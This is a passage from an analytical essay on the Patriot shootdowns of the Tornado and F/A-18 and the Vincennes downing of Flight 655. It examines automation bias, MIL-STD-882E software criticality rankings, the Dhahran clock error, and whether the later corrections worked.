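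That result is one reason the aircraft experiments may understate the problem in a Patriot battery. Their participants received advice that was wrong about half the time, while Patriot operators had few chances to see a label proved wrong. The participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas Patriot operators saw the label first and had no earlier judgement of their own to defend. Patriot operators also believed that hesitation could kill them, and a survey cannot reproduce that pressure.

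### Was it unreasonable to trust the label?

Calling the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado biased could be hindsight. The crews that shot down ballistic missiles also trusted Patriot's labels, and nobody accuses them of bias. A fair judgement depends on what the crew knew and could have checked before firing.

Much therefore depends on whether the crew had about a minute, as the RAF Board found, or less than ten seconds, as Hawley says. The Board's figure is probably the better estimate of their total time, because the Board was describing this particular crew. Hawley's figure comes from a sentence about engaging ballistic missiles, so he may have been using the Tornado loosely as an example of short timelines.

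If the crew had only ten seconds, automation bias would be the wrong term, because they could not have consulted any other evidence. In a minute, they could have watched how the track moved, even if a radio exchange through the neighbouring battery took too long.

The Tornado's rate of descent may have been a clue that it was not a missile heading for the battery. The aircraft started down from 23,000 feet and was at 17,938 feet when the Patriot missile hit it. If the crew's minute fell within that descent, the aircraft lost at most about 5,000 feet in that time, an average of no more than 84 feet per second. When the crew fired, it was some 25 kilometres away and roughly 18,000 feet up. An object travelling at 250 metres per second, a plausible speed for a jet, would have had to descend at about 180 feet per second to reach the battery from there, and a faster missile would have had to descend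 more quickly.

The aircraft was therefore coming in on a shallower path than one that led straight to the radar. This would not have ruled out an anti-radiation missile, which can fly a shallow path first and dive later. The public record does not show whether the operators' display included a rate of descent or whether anyone had taught them to look for one. But if they had a full minute, "no other data" is an overstatement.

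The crew also had to weigh the deaths each possible mistake would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the label is right, *L* the number of deaths they expect if they don't fire at a real missile, and *A* the number of people they would kill by firing at a friendly aircraft. Counting only lives, firing is the better choice when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *L*). A Tornado carries two people, so if a real missile would kill two soldiers on average, the crew should fire when the label is more likely right than wrong. If it would kill eight, they should fire whenever that probability is above 20%.

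By that standard, the crew's decision was reasonable given what the Army had taught them. Hawley writes that users continued to believe Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles, which would put *p* close to 100%. Holding fire would have made sense only if the crew's estimate had been much lower. If they had known to expect four false labels for every real anti-radiation missile, *p* would have been 20%. There would then have been no case for firing at once, even with eight lives at risk, and any chance to wait for better data would have made waiting the better choice.

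The Army had some of the information that would have lowered the estimate. Its operational tests had revealed misclassifications, and planners had reason to think Iraqi anti-radiation missiles were unlikely. Hawley recalls that an investigator who read his 1992 paper after the war told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. A general warning about automation is easier to get right than a forecast of a particular accident. The test results are better evidence than Hawley's recollection because they concerned the function that later failed.

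The hindsight objection therefore applies to the crew but not to the institution that trained them. That institution had a culture that discouraged checking even though its own tests had found errors, and "automation bias" fairly describes that culture. It is much less certain that the term describes what the operators were thinking during one minute in Kuwait.

Teaching crews to distrust every label would have been dangerous too. Hawley warns that in a mass missile attack, operators who trust the automation too little can hold it back until the attack overwhelms them. Even in Iraq, the battery that shot down the Tornado had engaged a real missile the day before. Its crew needed to know which labels were unreliable and when, starting with an anti-radiation missile label on a track that had no IFF reply and was descending towards a friendly airfield.

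## Software criticality: how the functions involved would be ranked

Patriot's developers knew the software could make mistakes and relied on operators to catch them. When safety engineers rank such software, they have to decide whether to rely on operators in the same way. If they count the operator as a safeguard, they may rank a function lower, and the developer then doesn't have to examine it as closely.

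### From severity and control to a level of rigor

US defence programmes take their method from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. The Pentagon amended edition E on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the main changes, which add a definition of civilian harm and require programmes to identify requirements for limiting it. Her list includes no change to the software tables, so the 2012 versions should still apply. She shows a draft of edition F as a future step. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, by Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024), still presented the amended edition E as the standard in use, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), marks it as the most current version.

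The worked example below applies this edition to much older weapons and assumes that a mistaken engagement counts as a "mishap", the standard's word for an accident.

For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. They cannot do the same for software, because historical data do not show how likely a particular function is to fail. They therefore combine severity with the amount of control the software has. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing by a contractor's safety engineer, sets out the procedure in four steps, which amount to this:

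1. Start with a hazard and assess its risk, including the severity of the harm.
2. Decide how much control the software has over the hazard. This gives its software control category.
3. Look up the severity and the control category in a matrix. This gives the criticality ranking, from 1 (highest) to 5, and the level of rigor that goes with it.
4. Check whether the developer did the required work. If so, use the results to reassess the risk. If not, record the risk level that the standard assigns to the missing work.

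Severity is easy to assign here because the worst of the four categories, catastrophic, covers any accident that could kill someone. The death of one F/A-18 pilot therefore falls into the same category as the deaths of 290 people on an airliner. Under *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide to applying the standard by the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, engineers use the severity a failure would have without any safeguards. An operator who might catch the error therefore does not lower the severity and can affect the ranking only through the control category.

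| Control category | What the software does | Ranking if the harm is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention" | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for "independent safety mechanisms" to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must immediately take "a predetermined action" | 1 |
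| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, or generates information for critical decisions, with "redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms" in either case | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Generates "information of a safety-related nature" for an operator's decisions, but no operator has to act to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | 5 |

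A control entity can be a person or another system. For ranking 1, the developer must analyse the software's requirements (what it must do), architecture (how the work is divided among its parts), design (how each part works) and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Ranking 2 does not require analysis of the code, and ranking 3 does not require analysis of the design either.

At catastrophic severity, categories 1 and 2 both lead to ranking 1, so giving an operator time to step in does not reduce the required analysis. The reduction starts at category 3. Even at category 4, the developer must analyse the requirements, where a rule suited to a different war from the one being fought would appear.

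A programme manager can leave required work undone, but must then document the resulting risk as high for ranking 1, serious for ranking 2 or medium for ranking 3. Before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, a representative of the future users must formally agree. A medium risk does not need that agreement, so a lower ranking can also mean fewer people must approve an omission.

The standard gives little detail about the analysis. Slides published in 2017 by NDIA, an American defence industry association, point out that the standard's table does not list the specific tasks or the evidence a developer must produce. Two developers could do very different amounts of work and both report that they had analysed the requirements. The joint services guide adds some of this detail. For each function, engineers consider what would happen if it were unavailable, malfunctioned, ran out of sequence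 or ran at the wrong time, and set its severity by the worst consequence.

### Ranking the three functions

A proper assessment would need design documents for Patriot and Aegis that are not public. The rankings here therefore depend on what investigators and Hawley reported about how the functions worked.

Choosing a control category also takes judgement. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, found little published guidance and proposed a method. They start with every top-level function in category 1 and move it down only if its control arrangements match the description of a lower category, so anyone who wants a lower ranking has to justify it.

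Three car functions illustrate the method. Automatic emergency braking stays in category 1. Cruise control that slows the car goes into category 2, because the driver watches the road and can brake without the software. Brake assist, which adds force after the driver stamps on the pedal, goes into category 3 because it cannot act until the driver does.

**Patriot's automatic launch at a ballistic missile track.** In automatic mode the software fires as soon as a suitable track and a ready launcher are available, which fits category 1. An engineer could argue for category 2, since the Army manual says an operator can override any automatic engagement. That argument holds only if the operator has enough time to override and some way of discovering that the track is false. The function gets ranking 1 under either category.

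The wartime standby rule did not supply the redundant mechanisms that category 3 requires. A person had to ready a launcher before it could fire, but that step did not require him to judge the track. The rule was also only a procedure, and it added no independent source of information.

Patriot labels a target as an anti-radiation missile, and a crew fires based on that label. If the battery in Kuwait was in semi-automatic mode, as seems likely, an operator had to agree to the launch. In that case, the labeling function resembles brake assist and fits the part of category 3 that covers commands a control entity must complete.

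Unlike a driver, who brakes because he has seen something on the road, the Patriot operator authorised a launch because the software had shown him a missile symbol, so an error in the label was likely to become an error in his decision. Category 3 also assumes "redundant sources of safety-significant information". The battery had few ways to check the label because it had no data link to its headquarters and had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The best argument for category 3 is that an engineer working years earlier might have assumed that a battery would have both the link and the codes.

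Category 2 fits the label better. It covers displays that require an immediate, predetermined action, and the Army had trained crews to answer such a threat quickly by firing. A note to the definition describes cases in which the time available "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Taken literally, this means the operator has no time to spare, which fairly describes a crew with a minute or less.

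The definition is written for an action that controls a hazard, whereas firing at the Tornado caused the deaths. A missed missile therefore fits the wording more easily than a false alarm does. But the definition also includes software failures that "allow" a mishap, and the false label allowed this one. Tran and colleagues assign a function that serves several purposes the highest control category that any of those purposes requires. So if the label belongs in category 2 because a crew depends on it to survive a real missile, the same code keeps that category when the danger is a false alarm.

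The Aegis IFF and altitude readouts informed Captain Rogers's decision without prescribing it. An altitude of 12,000 feet did not oblige him to fire or hold fire, so the "predetermined action" in category 2 is a poor match. The part of category 3 about information for critical decisions is a closer match.

Aegis also had some of the redundancy that category 3 requires. The airliner's transponder sent altitudes that agreed with the radar's, and the computers stored IFF replies separately from the device on which the supervisor read a military code. But the crew had to notice for themselves that the two IFF readings disagreed. Category 3 also requires redundancy in both detection and display, and the large screens could not show altitude in real time. If the redundancy is inadequate, category 2 is the cautious choice.

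Someone who saw Aegis as only an aid to human judgement might choose category 4. Part of its definition fits, if oddly, because the crew could have avoided shooting down the airliner by doing nothing. But the definition is limited to "safety-related" information, and elsewhere the Department of Defense standard restricts that term to marginal or negligible harm. Read strictly, category 4 cannot apply to a function that could contribute to a death. The matrix nevertheless has a cell for category 4 and catastrophic harm, so an engineer could easily think the combination was allowed.

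| Function | Control category | Ranking | Analysis required | Analysis dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot automatic launch | 1 or 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | None |
| Patriot anti-radiation missile label | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | None |
| | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | Code |
| Aegis IFF and altitude readouts | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | None |
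| | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | Code |
| | 4 (weakest case) | 3 | Requirements, architecture | Design, code |

All of these rankings also require in-depth safety testing. For the Patriot label, the choice of category decides only whether the developer must analyse the code. The choice would matter for a fault like the clock error at Dhahran, but the Tornado case mainly involved overly broad criteria, which the developer would have to analyse under either ranking.

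The choice matters more for Aegis, because the range gate's failure to follow the selected track was a design fault and ranking 3 omits design analysis. A careful analysis of the requirements might still have revealed the problem, but the developer would not have had to study how the device worked.

### Counting the operator as a safeguard

The general objection to this method is that it can reward a programme for putting a person between the software and the launch, even if that person has no means of catching the software's mistakes. It depends on five steps:

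1. When the possible harm is catastrophic, a function in category 3 needs less analysis than one in category 1 or 2.
2. An engineer can choose category 3 because a person must approve the software's output before anything happens.
3. The reduction in analysis is justified only if that person would catch many of the software's errors.
4. The crew that shot down the Tornado was badly placed to catch the error, because its picture of the track came mostly from the same software.
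5. The method can therefore reduce the analysis of a dangerous function on the strength of a safeguard that tends to fail when the software does.

The claim about reduced analysis follows from the matrix, although at category 3 only the analysis of code is reduced. The claim about justification depends on probability. Suppose, as an invented example, that Patriot mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If operators have their own evidence and approve only one in ten of the false labels, they shoot down one friendly aircraft in 10,000. If the label is nearly all they have to go on and they approve nine in ten, they shoot down about one in 1,100, so having a person in the loop hardly reduces the danger.

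The relevant figure is the share of wrong labels that operators approve, which can't be determined from their overall record. A crew that approved every label would have a perfect record as long as every label was correct.

Safety engineers can expose this dependence with a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that together lead to an accident. They use it to combine the probabilities of those failures. Slides published in 2018 by NDIA quote a rule from the Pentagon's software safety handbook that engineers must set the probability of a software error to one unless analysis supports a lower figure. This means assuming that the software will fail. All the protection must then come from the other safeguards, and in semi-automatic mode the main one is the operator. The right figure for operator error is how often operators go wrong when their screen is already wrong, because using their ordinary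 error rate would make the system look much safer than it was.

Tran and colleagues propose six tests of independence, which support the same point without numbers. Independent controllers receive data from different sources, make their own decisions and take their own actions. They are also built separately, operate separately and fail separately. The driver in the cruise control example does well on these tests because he can see the car ahead whether or not the radar can. The crew in Kuwait fails the first test because its data came through Patriot.

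The other two shootdowns support the objection much less. On Hawley's account, nobody separately approved the shot at the F/A-18, so an engineer would have had no approving operator to count and would have ranked the automatic launch function at 1. On the *Vincennes*, the men who reported a descent contradicted a correct altitude readout, so they failed independently of the computers. Their mistake is a reason to doubt that a person always makes a weapon safer, but it is not evidence that people copy a machine's errors.

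### What the definitions allow

Defenders of the standard can answer that the second step misstates the rules. Besides human approval, Category 3 requires redundant and independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, and it assumes that they can respond in time. Category 2 likewise refers to "independent safety mechanisms". An operator who can only repeat the software's judgement is not independent of it, so an engineer who counted him as a safeguard would be misapplying the standard.

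They can add that the standard already covers the situation in Kuwait. A display that requires immediate action falls in category 2 and gets ranking 1 when lives are at stake, so having an operator does not reduce the analysis required.

The wider rules on safeguards also favour the defenders. Engineers must first try to design a hazard out. If they cannot, they try to reduce the risk with design changes, then engineered safety features, then warning devices, and finally procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. The *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*, which the Pentagon published in 2010, includes a stricter rule from an earlier edition of the standard, under which a programme needs a waiver to rely only on warnings, cautions or other written advice for the two worst kinds of accident. Relying on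 crew training to handle known labelling errors would rank near the bottom of this order.

The text supports the defenders on the Patriot label. Category 2 fits better, the ranking should be 1, and an engineer could reach ranking 2 only by assuming independent checks that the battery in Kuwait did not have. The objection is therefore wrong about what the standard requires, though it has more force as a warning about how engineers might apply it.

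These definitions depend mostly on the word "independent", which is not in the standard's list of defined terms. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities call accurate assignment of the control category "imperative" and recommend considering the system's complexity, its autonomy and its authority to command. An engineer could consider all three without asking where the operator gets his information.

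Tran and colleagues' method is stricter than the standard, but it could still place a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode in category 3. Software belongs in that category if it needs an independent person's agreement before it acts, and the failure the method aims to exclude is software acting without that agreement. The battery could pass this part of the test with a reliable interlock that blocked every unauthorised launch. The interlock would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew agreed to the launch. Only the requirement that the person be independent could keep the battery out of category 3, and a busy engineer might take "independent" to mean only a separate person with his own button.

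The text is less clear about the Aegis readouts. They informed a decision to kill but did not call for a predetermined action, which category 2 requires. Their redundancy was also incomplete, which weakens the case for category 3, so they fall between the two definitions. With the burden of proof on the lower ranking, they would get ranking 1. An engineer who just looked for the closest description would probably choose category 3 and ranking 2.

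A ranking that depends on outside checks can also become wrong faster than engineers can redo it. The standard requires a programme to keep its hazard analysis up to date after a weapon enters service, taking account of changes in its users, interfaces and missions. One such change occurred when a battery arrived in Kuwait without its data link, which removed much of the case for category 3. But when a shipment of radios is late, engineers cannot analyse the weapon's code in the few days before a war. If a battery may have to fight cut off from its headquarters, they need to rank its software for that condition from the start.

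## Would criticality-based practice have prevented the shootdowns?

Under today's standard, the software functions behind all three shootdowns would probably receive one of the two highest criticality rankings. For that to have saved any of the aircraft, five things would have had to be true:

1. The safety programme counted shooting down a friendly or civil aircraft as a hazard.
2. Engineers gave the responsible software function a high ranking.
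3. The work required at that ranking exposed the flaw.
4. Someone with authority acted on the finding.
5. The remedy held in the field.

The claim holds only if all five steps succeed. If each had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance of preventing a shootdown would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But an accident with several causes gives engineers several chances to prevent it. The RAF Board named eight contributory factors for the Tornado, and fixing one of them might have been enough. Three independent remedies with a 33% chance each would give a 70% chance that at least one worked. These remedies would not have been independent, though, because the same few organisations would have had to approve them all.

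### Was a mistaken shot a "mishap"?

American military safety engineers work to prevent mishaps, but a mistaken shot doesn't fit the usual definition of a mishap well. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), the edition in force in 2003, commits the department to protecting people from "accidental death, injury, or occupational illness". The 2012 edition keeps that aim and defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event" causing death, injury or damage.

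Captain Rogers meant to fire when he turned the key on the *Vincennes*, and the crew in Kuwait probably authorised the shot at the Tornado. An engineer could therefore argue that in both cases the weapon did what its users wanted, and that choosing the right target is a matter for commanders and the rules of engagement. In the F/A-18 shootdown, if Hawley's account is right, the tactical director did not intend to launch at all. Engineers who listed only unintended launches as hazards would have covered the F/A-18 accident but missed the other two.

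This narrow reading is hard to defend. Nobody planned to kill the passengers of Flight 655 or the crew of the Tornado, and a train collision is still an accident even if the driver meant to pull the lever. US accident rules now treat friendly fire as a kind of accident. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), which applies to all the armed services, refers to "friendly fire mishaps". It requires a safety investigation, only to prevent further mishaps, and a separate legal investigation to gather evidence for claims, discipline and public disclosure. If a weapon system played a part in a serious mishap, the safety report must include the programme office's own analysis of the hazards that contributed.

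That instruction replaced one from October 2000, so its wording doesn't prove what the rules were in 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence, the RAF Board recommended sending its report to a "US Safety Board" as well as to the American board of officers, which suggests that the Army already treated fratricide as an accident. But an army can investigate a friendly-fire death as a mishap even if its weapon designers never listed friendly fire as a hazard 20 years earlier.

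The friendly-fire rules do not clearly cover a foreign airliner. In his inquiry, Fogarty established the facts and considered discipline, as a legal investigation would. The system safety standard has clearly covered such civilian deaths only since September 2023, when an amendment added "mitigating risk of civilian harm" to its aims. Hales quotes the new definition, which includes civilian casualties "resulting from military operations during the conduct of hostilities" and does not require the event to be accidental.

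Even that amendment was not mainly about identifying targets. The Pentagon plan behind it called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to render a weapon safe, abort it after launch or adjust its explosive yield, and dealt with target misidentification under a separate objective. An abort feature would have helped the *Vincennes* crew little, because the missiles hit 21 seconds after launch, while the crew still believed their target was an F-14.

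### The standards in force

The Pentagon has had a system safety standard since before either weapon entered service.

| Edition of MIL-STD-882 | Date | Where the two weapons stood |
|---|---|---|
| First | July 1969 | Patriot was in early development |
| A | June 1977 | Patriot was still in development |
| B | March 1984 | Patriot had entered service in January; the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655 in 1988 |
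| C | January 1993 | The Army was upgrading Patriot against ballistic missiles |
| D | February 2000 | Patriot shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003 |
| E | 2012 | Neither weapon's original developers could have used it |

The first edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882* (1969), had 22 pages, compared with 106 for the current text in GlobalSpec's catalogue. *MIL-STD-882B* (1984) had no detailed software tasks until a 1987 amendment called for hazard analysis of software requirements, design, code and user interaction. Edition C had software control categories similar to today's, while edition D largely let each programme choose its methods.

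The software tasks therefore came too late for Patriot's original software, including its automatic mode, and probably for the software aboard the *Vincennes*. But they were available for most of the upgrades that let Patriot defend against ballistic missiles.

It is unclear whether Patriot's developers used them, since a standard of this kind binds a contractor only if the contract requires it. Hawley lists system safety among the fields covered by MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting weapons to the people who use them, and writes that work on Patriot came to include those fields after 1985, so system safety was at least nominally part of Patriot's development. Neither Hawley nor the published inquiries mention a criticality ranking for the software that labelled tracks. Its absence from the inquiries is weak evidence that there was none, because the Department of Defense instruction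 normally keeps American safety investigators' findings and analyses confidential.

Ranking the software would probably not have been the obstacle. By the 2012 definitions, Patriot's automatic launch and missile label both rank 1 or 2, and the Aegis readouts probably do too.

### What Patriot's tests had already shown

Army testers had found Patriot's classification problem before 2003. Hawley, who later reviewed about two decades of assessments and test reports, writes that the software mislabelled tracks in a series of operational tests, in which soldiers use a weapon much as they would in war. He recalls that some of these tests, held after the near misses of the 1991 Gulf War, produced some of the same kinds of incident. He does not give the test data, so outsiders cannot tell how often the software mislabelled tracks or whether testers ever saw it label an aircraft as an anti-radiation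 missile.

Engineers could also have found by calculation the problem that led Patriot to mistake the Tornado for a missile. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, Theodore Postol asked how the software could take a subsonic aircraft for a supersonic missile. He said the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about Mach 2. He estimated that a HARM would cover 120,000 to 140,000 feet in the minute the crew had, compared with 50,000 to 70,000 feet for the Tornado.

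If he was right about the threat, a minimum speed would have excluded the Tornado. Patriot's criteria covered missiles from around the world, some of which may be slower than the HARM. Even so, an engineer who compared the criteria with the speeds and descents of returning fighters would have seen the overlap.

The tests are weaker evidence for the F/A-18. If interference between two radars created the missile track, a test with a single battery could not have reproduced it. Testing also could not have covered the standby rule, because commanders introduced it after the loss of the Tornado. Hazard analysis could still have revealed part of the danger, because engineers should ask what happens if each function runs at the wrong time. Asking this about the command that readies a launcher would have shown that the command also fires a missile if the system is in automatic mode with a suitable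 track on the screen.

A design analysis would probably have caught the range gate problem on the *Vincennes*, because someone had only to ask what the device would display if the operator forgot to move the gate. The false reports of descent would have been harder to foresee, because the altitude readout was correct. Engineers would have had to watch crews at work in an overloaded control room. They might then have learned that altitude trends were hard to follow, but they could hardly have predicted that one man would report a climb as a dive.

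The most serious gap in Patriot's testing concerned the operators. Developers assumed that crews could make up for the known classification errors, an assumption that Hawley says was "never verified empirically". A small simulator test could have checked it. Testers could have shown crews a mix of real and false missile tracks and counted how many false ones they fired at. If the trials were independent, a crew that rejects 90% of false tracks would reject 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. A run of 29 correct rejections would therefore have been good evidence that crews caught at least nine in ten. A few wrong shots early on would have cast doubt on the assumption.

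Hawley blames the Army for treating soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance. Testers then relied heavily on questionnaires, even though new operators often "don't know what they don't know". When crews had too little training for a test, planners often scripted events the crews could handle, which removed the surprises most likely to reveal a problem. Much of his account comes from a test held after the war, but he saw the same bias in other tests.

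### Why the findings changed so little

Patriot's developers responded to the classification errors mainly by planning more technology, such as greater use of artificial intelligence and ways to recognise aircraft that do not answer an interrogation. Later software did not fully solve the problem. The Army's Patriot community accepted what Hawley calls the developers' "apparent lack of urgency".

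The Army's rules also made findings about training and procedures easier to ignore than findings about equipment. When testers found a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitored progress on it. The rules required nothing similar for problems with training or procedures. In a later Patriot test, the evaluator concluded that it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible for those areas.

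Reviewers commonly dismissed problems with human performance as isolated training issues that someone could fix later, and Hawley writes that most never received attention. Developers could therefore treat a known software error as a training need. Once they had decided that operators would compensate for the error, no programme manager was accountable for whether operators could do so.

Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army reduced the experience and training of the Patriot crews it relied on as a safeguard. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his view, officials often considered the requirement met by little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

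This account comes mainly from Hawley, who had an interest in showing that his own warnings were right, but the Defense Science Board independently found the same pattern in encrypted IFF, where a known weakness had gone uncorrected. The *Vincennes* shootdown did not prompt the Army to act either. According to Hawley, the Army's assessments of human performance on Patriot never mentioned the shootdown, although specialists had discussed it widely.

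Today, a representative of the future users must agree to any high or serious risk, and this rule might have helped. If it had applied to Patriot's labelling errors, someone speaking for the crews would have had to consider the test results. Hawley says the users either never heard about the errors or did little about them, so requiring their representative's signature would have been an improvement.

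Requiring a signature would not in itself have corrected the software, though. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, senior officers facing a real ballistic missile threat might well have accepted the risk. The people who had to act would largely have been those who had already left the problem unsolved. The weakest premise for both Patriot shootdowns is that they would have acted. There is no comparable evidence about the *Vincennes*, because nobody is known to have reported the range gate problem before July 1988.

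### Dhahran and the value of checking code

The 1991 failure at Dhahran, in which Patriot's drifting clock made a battery miss an incoming Scud, is the best case for checking code rigorously. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The General Accounting Office's figures match what happens if a program cuts off one tenth after 23 binary digits. The stored value is then too small by about 0.0000000954. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so after *h* hours:

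clock error in seconds = *h* × 36,000 × 0.0000000954

This reproduces the timing errors that the auditors listed. Multiplying the timing error by the target's speed gives how far the radar's search area shifts. The auditors' figure of 687 metres after 100 hours implies a speed of 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere they give a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At that speed, the shift would be about 575 metres.

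Either distance was far too great for Patriot to track the Scud. Officials told the auditors that Patriot would not track a Scud once its search area had shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours, so Patriot would reach that limit after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

*Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) identifies two design faults. The program stored time in a form unsuited to the calculation, and it used the time since the system had started, which the prediction did not need. The software engineer Martyn Thomas had pointed out to Ladkin that the time since the start of the current radar scan would have been enough.

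Ladkin uses a counterfactual test to judge whether the accident would still have happened if one thing had been different and everything else as similar as possible. Correcting either fault would have prevented the failure, so the test cannot show which mattered more. He considers it a norm of professional programming to store each quantity in a suitable form. A code review to that standard should have caught the conversion error no matter how long anyone expected Patriot to run.

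A less strict reviewer might have let the error pass, because it stayed small over the few hours that the designers expected the system to run. After four hours it came to about nine metres for a target flying at 1,500 miles per hour, the fastest they had planned for. Ladkin notes that it is unclear whether the written requirements limited running time. An endurance test would have exposed the error, and the Army ran one after the accident.

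Code analysis is also what distinguishes ranking 1 from ranking 2, so a high ranking could have made a real difference here, but only if the safety programme counted a failed interception as a hazard. It might not have, because an enemy missile caused the deaths.

Engineers found the fault two weeks before the attack, but 28 people still died. The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office on 11 February 1991, and the office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and they did not use the Israeli data to calculate the limit.

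Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack. The General Accounting Office says it reached Dhahran on 26 February, so the accounts are compatible. Restarting the computer every few hours would have reset the clock, and each restart took only 60 to 90 seconds. A warning that gave the 20-hour limit might have been enough.

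### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose work McCarthy applied to the Tornado, argues that most serious accidents involving software happen when the software does what its designers specified but the specification is wrong or incomplete for the situation. Others arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended. In both cases, checking code more rigorously against its specification makes the software more reliable but no safer.

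The shootdowns fit this argument well. Patriot followed its criteria as written when it classified the Tornado as a missile. Near Karbala, the standby setting and automatic mode each worked as intended, but together they led to a fatal launch against a false track.

Hawley found a similar weakness in how the Army organised its work. MANPRINT treated training, system safety and the design of controls and displays as separate fields. Problems with automation's effects on the operators' job spanned several of these fields and "simply fell through the cracks".

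Defenders of criticality-based practice can reply that it already includes hazard analysis and requirements analysis. Engineers start from the hazards rather than the code, and when lives are at stake, today's standard requires them to analyse the requirements of any software that controls or informs a dangerous function. Anyone doing this properly would have had to ask whether very broad missile criteria were suitable for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

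The reply is right about what the practice includes, but it does not show that a high ranking would have helped. The extra analysis of design and code would have been most useful for the range gate on the *Vincennes* and the clock at Dhahran. It would have added little for the Tornado, where the flaw was in the requirements. Somebody needed to ask which friendly aircraft could meet the criteria, and an engineer who did not count a mistaken shot as a hazard had little reason to do so.

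### Remedies in the field

Some remedies are more likely than others to keep working in wartime. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have been part of the software or its settings, so they would probably have protected the Tornado even from a battery with no data link and no Mode 1 codes. Relying on operators to check the software's label against other information would have helped much less, because the battery's crew had little other information.

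The standby rule was meant to prevent another loss like the Tornado's, but it failed within about ten days. A filter for false tracks would have been more reliable, but engineers would first have had to find what caused them. Crews in Iraq were coping with false tracks by much cruder means. In The Register's article, the reporter Robert Riggs recalls a Raytheon technician running into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

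Engineers also need recordings from the field to correct such faults. In 1991 American commanders chose not to attach external recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. The Israelis did use recorders, and their data revealed the clock error. Postol inferred from the British Ministry of Defence's summary that the battery that shot down the Tornado was not recording either. He may be right, since the summary mentions only the aircraft's own recorder, but it does not confirm his inference.

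On the *Vincennes*, a range gate that followed the selected track would have worked in battle because the operator would not have had to remember anything. It would probably have removed the false military code, although Admiral Crowe thought that Rogers would have faced the same decision without the code. Showing on the large screen that the aircraft was climbing would have had a better chance of changing the outcome, since Rogers held his fire until he heard reports of a dive.

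The verdicts below take each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones held.

| Premise | Flight 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme counted it as a hazard | Doubtful | Plausible | Likely, if the launch was unintended |
| The function ranked high | Likely | Yes | Yes |
| The work exposed the flaw | Likely for the range gate, unlikely for the false descent | Yes | Partly |
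| Someone acted | Unknown | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The remedy held in the field | Likely, but it might not have changed the decision | Likely for narrower criteria | Doubtful |
| **Prevention overall** | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |

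## Whether the corrections worked

After the shootdowns, the Army and the Navy changed their orders, training and equipment. If the diagnosis behind a change was right, the kind of error it was meant to prevent should have become rarer.

Counting later shootdowns is a slow way to check whether the corrections worked. In 2003 Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of flying 61,000 sorties without a shootdown. A clean record would need to be at least that long to be good evidence of improvement, and batteries would need to have been free to fire throughout. Operational tests can give an answer sooner, because testers can show a crew a larger number of difficult tracks in a few weeks than a war might produce in years.

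### Withdrawing permission to fire

The Air Force has operational control of Patriot units. After the loss of the F/A-18, it took away their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, a battery could then fire only if the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. The crew that shot down the Tornado had not needed this approval.

The order worked in the narrow sense that Patriot fired nothing more during the war. But it did not make the system's labels more accurate, and it left troops exposed to ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that ballistic missile engagements are often over too quickly for a crew to get permission first, so in his view the order effectively took Patriot out of combat. This did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came.

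Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The absence of mistaken shootdowns under those restrictions is weak evidence that the software or the crews had improved, since a battery could no longer fire on a mislabelled aircraft unless someone outside the battery agreed. But the restrictions improve on the wartime standby rule because the person who approves the shot belongs to a different organisation and presumably sees more of the air traffic than one battery's radar does. The battery in Kuwait had lacked such an independent check.

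### The 2006 test

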